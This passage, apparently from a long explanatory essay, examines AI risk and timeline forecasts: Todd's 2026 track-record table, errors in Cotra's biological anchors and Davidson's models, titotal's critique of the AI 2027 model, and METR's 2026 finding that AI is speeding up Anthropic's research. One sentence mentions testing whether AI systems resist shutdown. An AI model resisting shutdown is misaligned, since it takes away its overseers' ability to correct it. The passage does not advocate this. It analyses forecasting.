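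Molly Hickman, who had worked on the adversarial collaboration and then joined the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. They use phrases like "very unlikely", which readers interpret differently. Epstein had made a similar point about people who avoid formal models. Hickman also thinks that changes in an estimate are informative even when its level is doubtful. On Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators in the press contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman argues that, for policymakers, identifying what might come before a catastrophe matters more than the exact spread of people's estimates.

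In Hickman's example, you put the risk from AI at one in a million. You would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which you consider 1% likely. These numbers are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes one in 100,000 to the total risk, ten times your original estimate. The example helps the case for using numbers, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if you had said "tiny", "small" and "unlikely".

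The example of Ukraine supports Hickman's case less than it seems to. Forecasters had news to react to every day, and everyone knew the answer within three months. An extinction forecast for 2100 has neither advantage, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept what Hickman says about Ukraine and keep their conclusion. Hickman's case is strongest for the conditional questions about what would raise or lower the risk, which FRI's participants were also looking for.

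None of this is evidence that the risk is low. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could distrust all the estimates and still state that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. The reader added that policies that work if the risk is negligible should also work if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle about who has to argue, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the sceptics' 0.12% and gives the remaining 10% to the worried group's 20%. Their estimate should be about 2.1%, some 18 times the figure they mostly believe. That number is as subjective as the ones it comes from, so it wouldn't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, but it shows why doubting the estimates doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

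### Track records to late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. They came mainly from an FRI panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about progress than most of its members. The research group Epoch AI supplied the revenue figures, and the forecast about mathematics came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

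| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
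| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem of the order of a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

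Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

Todd was grading his own predictions as well as other people's, and most of the questions depended on whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024. People who expected it to slow down again were wrong about nearly everything, so the table shows something closer to one big surprise than to six separate ones. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, two were much too slow and three fell within his stated ranges.

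Still, the AI experts forecast the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters did, which weakens one piece of advice from Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote that anyone who gives these risk estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters', because trained generalists had outperformed specialists in earlier research. The experts' forecasts weren't reliable either, as the median forecast of 2054 for mathematics shows.

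Everyone underestimated progress, but that alone is not a reason to raise everyone's estimate of extinction. Benchmark scores and revenue are evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and the sceptics in FRI's study already gave a 90% chance that it will arrive by 2100. Raising the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 100%, with the others unchanged, increases his total only from 5% to 8%. Faster progress could also affect the later premises, for instance by leaving less time for safety research, but that link needs a separate argument because FrontierMath scores don't measure it.

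A record of forecasts about those later stages would be more informative. It would show how well forecasters predicted whether AI systems resist shutdown in tests, whether developers find and fix the cause, and whether governments act on warnings. Most of the questions in FRI's study resolve in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much we should then trust the more accurate group's forecasts about 2100.

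## Why did the biological anchors model underestimate the pace of AI?

Carlsmith's first premise, that power-seeking AI systems will be feasible by 2070, depends partly on how much computing power developers will be able to buy. Forecasters can look up what chips cost and how much developers spend on them, and project both forward. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind and announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Her forecast concerns transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) describes as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

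Cotra's model, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system using the methods of 2020, and how much a developer could afford in each later year. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), while Cotra's median estimate for a transformative system was about 10³⁵, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

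### Six anchors and three trends

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative system would take, so Cotra started from natural processes that had produced intelligence and estimated how much computation each involved.

| Anchor | What it measures | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
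| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples that last hours to weeks | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples that last years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10% |

The horizon matters because a network learns from many examples, and an example that lasts a year takes far more computation than one that lasts a second. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Each anchor is a range, and the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) points out.

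Cotra estimated how much computation a developer could afford by projecting three trends: how much developers would spend on a single training run, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how fast algorithms would improve. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers measure "effective compute" by multiplying the computation used in training by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for some ability, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

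The biological anchors model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra set the trends in her model in advance, so AI systems in it never speed up the research that produces better ones. Tom Davidson added this feedback in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. In his simulation, investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of people's tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research. Investors also spend more as they see what AI is worth.

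Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. In his model's median run, developers get from the 20% level to the full level in three years. They would need ten if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate he started from. Rising investment and AI's own contribution to research account for the difference. The feedback brought the forecast forward by about a decade, to the early 2040s, but Davidson took the total compute requirement from Cotra's anchors and started with growth rates similar to hers.

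### What each wrong number cost

It is too early in 2026 to judge a forecast for 2052 outright, but its inputs can already be checked. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares those inputs with what happened, using a report card on Davidson's model from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. Effective compute would take about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the lower rate and about 12 years at the higher one.

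The 3.6 is probably a mistake. Earlier in the same essay, it is Epoch AI's figure for the actual growth in physical computation, the operations that chips carry out, before accounting for better algorithms. It also doesn't fit Cotra's forecast, because growth at that rate from 2020 would close the gap in 22 years, in 2042, a decade before her median. Crox reports that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. At 2.5-fold growth, the gap takes 30 years to close, which gives 2050, much closer to Cotra's median.

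We can also use Crox's figures to correct one input at a time. They imply that the 2.5 combined roughly twofold growth in physical computation with 1.25-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Actual growth was about fourfold and threefold, respectively. The calculation below starts from GPT-3 in 2020 and keeps each growth rate constant.

| Inputs | Physical computation, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Date |
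| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 17 | 2037 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 2035 |
| Both corrected | 4 | 3 | 12 | 11 | 2031 |

Alexander blames algorithms for most of the error and thinks Cotra came impressively close on spending and chip prices. On Crox's figures, the error on algorithms was only slightly larger than the error on spending and chip prices. The model also left out a smaller factor, the length of training runs, which Epoch AI found has grown about 1.2-fold a year since 2010. Removing that factor from the 10.7 would delay the date by only a year.

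### One study of image recognition

Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, she had given the least thought to algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognise objects in photographs. They retrained six leading programs dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The trend across the six was for the required computation to halve every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

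Cotra then lowered this rate to a halving every two or three years. She reasoned that researchers competing on a narrow test can work directly on what it measures, whereas nobody can yet practise on transformative AI. She also thought transformative AI might require progress on several separate problems, such as vision and movement. These arguments were sensible, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. If she had used the study's figure and changed nothing else, the simple calculation would have given 2043 instead of 2050. The other eight years of the error on algorithms come from the study.

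Alexander attributes this to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching a 2012 program was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, while many remained for the most advanced language models.

Better use of the available evidence would not have fixed this. Cotra also had data on software for scheduling and similar problems, where computing time halved every 13 months, and a colleague's summary of an older survey, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even the fastest of these rates is about a 1.9-fold improvement a year, well short of 3-fold.

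### The rerun that gives 2030

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Epoch AI's growth rates alone move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034, so they don't fully account for the 2030 date that Alexander attributes to them.

His other change was to lower the estimate of the training compute needed for full automation. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and estimated that training them had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that automating all tasks would take a million times more compute than automating 1% of them. These figures imply that full automation takes about 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's original 10³⁶. This change alone moves the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together give late 2028. Crox then let growth slow as training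 became too expensive, and tried optimistic and pessimistic inputs. His scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The larger of the two changes therefore has less data behind it. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence, but using 1% instead raises the requirement only to 5 × 10³², which delays developers by less than half a year at 12-fold growth. The gap of six orders of magnitude matters more. In his pessimistic scenario, Crox widens it to eight, which raises the requirement to 10³⁵, about where Cotra had put it. In his earliest scenario, AI can do every task by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December of that year.

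Alexander takes the 2030 date as a sign that Cotra's framework was sound apart from a couple of bad inputs. He is right about the framework, but Crox's central estimate replaces Cotra's anchors with an extrapolation from existing AI systems. Biology still plays a part, because Davidson based the six-order-of-magnitude gap partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

### Were the anchors irrelevant?

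Yudkowsky had attacked the anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). The essay includes an imaginary argument with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had forecast human-level machines from a regular graph of computing power. Yudkowsky argued that machines and brains work differently, so the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation obsolete.

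Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest ones roughly cancel, and keeping only a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days barely changes the forecast date. A critical response to Alexander from February 2026 argues that this is worrying rather than reassuring. An economist's growth forecast that included a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens would not become trustworthy just because the two balanced out. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in nematodes, tiny worms whose neural computation presumably had little to do with how humans became intelligent.

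The critics are right that cancelling out is no evidence for the middle anchor, which has to be defended separately. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a flaw in that anchor in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 300 times, less efficient than the brain. She based this on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves, along with the energy efficiency of a recent chip. But most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so someone making them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same number.

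This matters because the model starts from the compute training would need using 2020 algorithms, then lowers that requirement every year as algorithms improve. If the estimate doesn't belong to any particular year, nobody knows when to start lowering it. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this problem. At the slow progress Cotra assumed, starting 20 years too early or too late changes the requirement by about two orders of magnitude. At threefold progress a year, the change is more than nine orders of magnitude, so correcting the growth rate makes the flaw much more serious.

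*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviewed criticisms of the evolution anchor and recalculated it from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. It assumed that living things turn energy into computation no more efficiently than a human brain or body does. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, compared with Cotra's 10⁴¹. At 2.5-fold growth, even the lower limit moves the date for that anchor by less than two years, and the anchor has only a 10% weight in the forecast. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress, which rested mostly on six image-recognition programs, moved the whole forecast by 15 years.

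### Did a new method overtake the forecast?

Alexander doesn't think the new methods Yudkowsky predicted have arrived. Progress has mostly followed smooth trends in computation and efficiency, as Cotra expected. The main exception is that since 2024 developers have trained AI models to reason at length before answering, which uses a lot of computation in addition to training. Alexander considers this change too small, on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, to explain the biological anchors model's error.

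Yudkowsky answered that he had meant exactly this kind of thing. His 2021 essay had said that an improvement within existing methods could still ruin the calculation if it raised efficiency faster than Cotra assumed. The February response agrees, and adds that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

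The growth rates that Crox used describe trends that were mostly in place before reasoning models, and they are enough to move the simple calculation from 2050 to 2031, so reasoning models aren't needed to explain why the date was wrong. But tracking only training computation now misses part of the progress, because some of it comes from computation that a model uses while it answers. Yudkowsky was also right that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, though that is easier to get right than a date. He argued that deep learning could succeed early or a new method could appear in the meantime. So far events have followed the first route, which was the one Cotra had modelled.

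### One or two numbers did the work

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model essentially depended on one assumption, that Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, would continue. If computing power keeps growing, it will eventually exceed almost any requirement, including the computation needed to rerun evolution. He also noted briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition.

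Alexander thinks nostalgebraist's main criticism was wrong, because AI seems likely to reach human level before Moore's Law ends, but that nostalgebraist was right about how the model behaves. The arithmetic supports the second point. At the original growth rate, a requirement ten times larger delays the date by two and a half years, while doubling the yearly growth in effective compute brings it forward by 13 years. An author with limited time should therefore spend it on the growth rates, although Cotra says she spent most of hers on the requirement. Her choice wasn't unreasonable, since an estimate that spans 20 orders of magnitude creates 50 years of uncertainty at 2.5-fold annual growth. But her results already showed that uncertainty, while leaving out the possible error in the growth rates.

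Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that Cotra had used a range of values for the requirement but fixed numbers for other inputs, such as the pace of algorithmic progress. He concluded that the model was overconfident. He also had two more years of data than Cotra, and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Alexander suspects that if the model had used ranges for these inputs too, a formal sensitivity analysis would have shown that they were crucial.

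It would have identified them, but it might not have produced a much better forecast. The halving times in Cotra's sources ran from 13 to 36 months. With the original growth in physical computation, these give dates between 2041 and 2050, which excludes the early 2030s. To do better, she would have needed a wider range than her data supported, because nobody had yet measured the progress of large language models. She would have had to choose that range by judging how limited the data were, since no formula could replace that judgment.

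Some of Alexander's readers offered a less charitable explanation. A date around 2030 would have sounded absurd to many people in 2020, so if the rate for algorithms had been higher, Cotra might have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable. Alexander doubts this because Cotra used practically the only relevant study. In 2022, however, she moved her median to about 2040 and attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to new events. The revision shows that a conscientious author could have reached a date ten years earlier with much the same information, but it isn't evidence of bad faith.

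### Using the framework without the date

A review posted under Cotra's announcement compared the framework to a climate model and recommended that everyone use it to make a forecast from their own numbers. Some people did so straight away and got dates around 2030. The model was good for this because it gave people who disagreed about dates a short list of quantities to debate, most of which could be measured. Epoch AI has since measured the growth of spending, chip efficiency, training time and algorithmic progress, which let Crox find the errors within five years instead of waiting until 2052. Later forecasters have kept much of the framework, though some now extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete instead of comparing AI with a brain.

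Cotra had written that "the particular quantitative estimates are very much in flux", and asked readers not to share the key graphs on their own. But a forecast date is easier to share than a framework. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a March 2023 survey of where people got their views on when transformative AI would arrive. Apart from their own reasoning, they most often deferred to Cotra's report.

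## What did outside reviewers find in the AI 2027 timelines model?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month-by-month story, written up by Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. One of its five research appendices uses a model to forecast when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, who had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Nikola Jurkovic each ran the model with their own parameters, extrapolating the length of the tasks AI could complete.

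### From task lengths to a date

The task lengths come from METR, which gives software tasks to people and AI models and records how long the people take. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it was 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. METR based these trends on only 11 AI models and three different sets of tasks.

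Time horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, they are around 20 times longer on programming tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' own work. A forecaster therefore has to judge which time horizon on METR's tasks would correspond to a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years, partly to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, and Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

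The simpler of the project's two methods projects the time horizon forward until it reaches the threshold, then adds some months for the AI to become fast and cheap. It also lets progress speed up as AI starts to help with research. A computer repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn parameters. In a little under half of the runs, the underlying growth is exponential, so the time horizon doubles every T₀ months from its starting value H₀:

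H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

A similar share of runs uses a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6. Call the reduction α, so that here α = 0.1. The time needed for n doublings is then the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)^(n−1) = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)^n)/α

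Rearranging gives (1 − α)^n = 1 − αt/T₀, and taking logarithms gives the number of doublings after t months:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀)/ln(1 − α)

The time horizon is H₀ × 2^n, which simplifies to:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The expression in brackets falls to zero at t = T₀/α, and a number close to zero raised to a negative power is very large. With the model's central values, the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, around January 2029. This date is the same for any starting horizon because T₀/α does not depend on H₀.

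The table shows both curves before any speed-up from AI's help with research. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Months after the start | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 160 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

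The exponential and superexponential curves would still be hard to tell apart after a year of data. Accepting the superexponential curve largely determines the forecast, because the choice of threshold then matters much less. Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, and using it delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the superexponential one.

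### What the code did

The project's write-up contained almost no equations, so the computational physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the formula above from a verbal description and the program's code. He found that every run set α to exactly 10%, with no uncertainty and no explanation. With the other central values unchanged, the superexponential curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold after 51 months if α is 5%, 37 months if it is 10%, and 28 months if it is 15%. The published spread of dates left out this uncertainty of nearly two years, although Lifland had added it in a revision shortly before the critique appeared.

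A Reddit user tried starting the model from a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter. No AI system with such a horizon could do anything useful. The most likely date for a superhuman coder in the simulations was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the exponential runs depend on the starting point. On the superexponential curve with central values, the horizon takes 44 months to grow from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes and then one more month to become infinite.

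titotal also ran the model backwards, to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that AI research in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms only 3% to 30% faster. Before AI tools existed, the model's research speed was lower than the speed of people working without AI, which makes no sense. The median superexponential curve also missed METR's past measurements badly. The "exponential" curve fitted them somewhat better, but once AI's help with research speeds it up, it is no longer exponential.

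The *AI 2027* website also had a graph with a smooth curve rising through METR's measurements, but neither version of the timelines model had produced that curve. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the forecasters had drawn it to give a rough sense of the model. The caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling instead of 10%, and the graph left out METR's two earliest AI models, which fitted the curve less well. Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, later compared new AI models with the curve, and Alexander called it "AI 2027's prediction". Readers who saw new results fall on the curve could easily have taken them as support for a forecast that the curve did not represent.

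The forecasters preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps", which starts by estimating when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In the write-up, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got a range of early 2026 to early 2027. But the code used dates each forecaster had chosen instead of this result, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first said the write-up omitted these dates, then retracted this when he found them in a table. The fitted curve was also largely a guess, because the forecasters had to assume a maximum possible score. When titotal estimated that maximum from the data, the best fit implied that AI had already nearly reached it.

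To show how little the past data constrain forecasts, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each. Both followed METR's measurements closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting some measurements more than others. Some reached a superhuman coder in 2026, others in the 2030s, and one never did. He endorsed none of them but objected that the project had built its forecast on a narrow part of this range without showing why that part was right.

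### What the forecasters conceded and defended

The project had offered to pay for criticism, and it awarded $500 each to titotal and another reviewer, Peter Johnson. Its full answer, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, came out in early December 2025. The forecasters disagreed with most of the critique but admitted several errors, including a bug in the code.

The bug was in how the model increased AI's contribution to research. Lifland assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code multiplied these numbers and took the square root, which gives 3.06. Lifland had meant to do this only with the part above 1, which is AI's contribution, and that gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. With the correct formula, the speedup can never fall below 1 in the past, and the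 median date moves nine months later.

In the simpler method with Lifland's parameters, fixing everything that titotal and Johnson had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters emphasise that 30% is still substantial, and they call such revisions normal in a young field, citing a correction of about ten years to Davidson's 2023 model. That is a fair defence of taking 2027 seriously, but a careful outsider could find the errors that had kept the probability above half in about 300 lines of code.

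With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched past data much better and the exponential curve matched it worse. The forecasters admit the good fit was partly luck, because they had never run this test before publishing. They don't think a poor fit should rule out a curve when the measurements are so few. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* likewise argues that titotal demanded too close a fit to past data in several places.

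They apologised for the graph and found another mistake in it. The curve made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the time horizon itself. They pointed out that the published curve was higher in 2025 than the timelines model's typical run. New AI models that matched the curve were therefore ahead of the forecast, so the graph had understated the case for fast progress. This addresses the suspicion that the graph exaggerated the evidence, but not the complaint that readers were looking at the wrong curve.

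The forecasters respond to the 15-nanosecond test by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, they must have been slower before. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This is a good answer to the test, but it also shows how much the forecast relies on the current doubling time, which METR's data can't determine precisely. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had a time horizon of 26 minutes. The forecasters calculated a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about four counting from the publication of their timelines model on 1 April. They used 3.2 months for the latter interval, but it is actually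 4.2 months, which makes the doubling time 5.3 months.

The forecasters now think they should have given superexponential growth a higher probability than their original 45%. One of their arguments, which METR had also made, is that an AI that outperforms human experts at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers are ever to build such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also argue that doublings of the time horizon could come faster as tasks get longer. Getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, each piece of which helps with only some tasks, whereas getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year projects mostly requires planning and noticing mistakes, which help with every long project.

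These arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends upwards, but they don't establish when or by how much. The forecasters themselves say that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland estimated the difficulty of different tasks without checking what his answers implied, and they worked out to a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. His intuition therefore suggests a curve that bends later and more sharply than the model's. He kept the formula because he found no better one that was equally simple. The formula also has consequences that are hard to explain. With its original values, the time horizon goes from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without any help from AI researchers.

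The deepest disagreement was about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal advises people to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and not to base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or a good match with data. The forecasters reply that people can't avoid relying on some view of the future. Someone who chooses law school, for instance, assumes that lawyers will still have work in ten years. Even "extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance of advanced AI arriving in each of the next 1,000 years or a serious chance of it arriving in the next three, and these call for different plans. They conclude that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". *The practical value of flawed models* also defends using such models, although its author had praised the critique and put the probability of superexponential growth at roughly zero.

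When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's two models had medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his personal median was 2030 because he expected factors outside the models to cause delays. The corrected version of the simpler model gave November 2029, close to his personal median. In this case, the model needed more correction than his judgment did. Still, titotal could find the bug only because the forecasters had published their code, and an intuitive forecast can't be checked for errors in the same way.

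Later measurements favoured fast growth. In the forecasts that Todd checked, the 80% time horizon reached three hours in April 2026, a year after the model's starting date. Both central curves in the table are below two hours then. Three hours is a twelvefold increase, which requires a doubling about every three and a third months. A steady exponential at that pace would explain the result as well as a superexponential curve, so the result is evidence about the speed of growth but provides little evidence about its shape.

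### A new model and a surprise

The AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 and published updated forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The new model drops RE-Bench and treats skill at choosing experiments separately from skill at writing code. It also allows for research becoming harder as the easy discoveries run out. Its simulations begin in 2012, so anyone can compare their early years with what happened. Growth is still superexponential, but the model now measures each doubling in effective compute instead of calendar time, with each typically needing 8% less than the one before. Overall, its dates were later than the original model's.

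The forecasters also changed what they were forecasting, so dates from different versions are easy to confuse.

| Milestone | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | Does any coding task that a company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
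| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks |

The first version of the new model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported that the forecasters had moved their dates only slightly earlier and had become somewhat more confident because of better evidence and modelling. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

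Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

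Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks, or because its earlier scores were too low. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

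Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR says much of this material was open to more than one interpretation.

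Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. One way to get this number is to count 80% of a doubling (2^0.8, or about 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The original model's forecasts had needed to be moved more than two years later, and now its successor was too slow. The forecasters concluded that something in the model was wrong and tested several explanations, but could not settle on one. Events with a 4% chance do happen, however, and the 1.7 is uncertain. Replacing the doubling with METR's estimate of 1.4 gives a speed-up of only 1.3.

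They then used several methods to forecast a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much people say AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in speed-up per point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
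| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

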